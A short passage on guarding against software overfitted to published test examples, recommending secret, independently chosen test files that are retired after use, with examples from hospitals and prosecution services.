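An institution can guard against software that is fitted to the published examples by keeping some test files secret and including in them kinds of facts that the published examples lack. The people who choose the facts shouldn't work for the developer. The institution should also retire files once the developer has seen the results, because a developer who knows that the software failed on a particular text message can fix that case and nothing else. A large gap between the scores on published and secret files would suggest that the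 developer had done this.

Secret files are harder to arrange in some fields than in others. A hospital can have actors record new consultations every year, but a prosecution service has to find closed cases that no model has seen in news reports or published judgments, which rules out many well-known miscarriages of justice.
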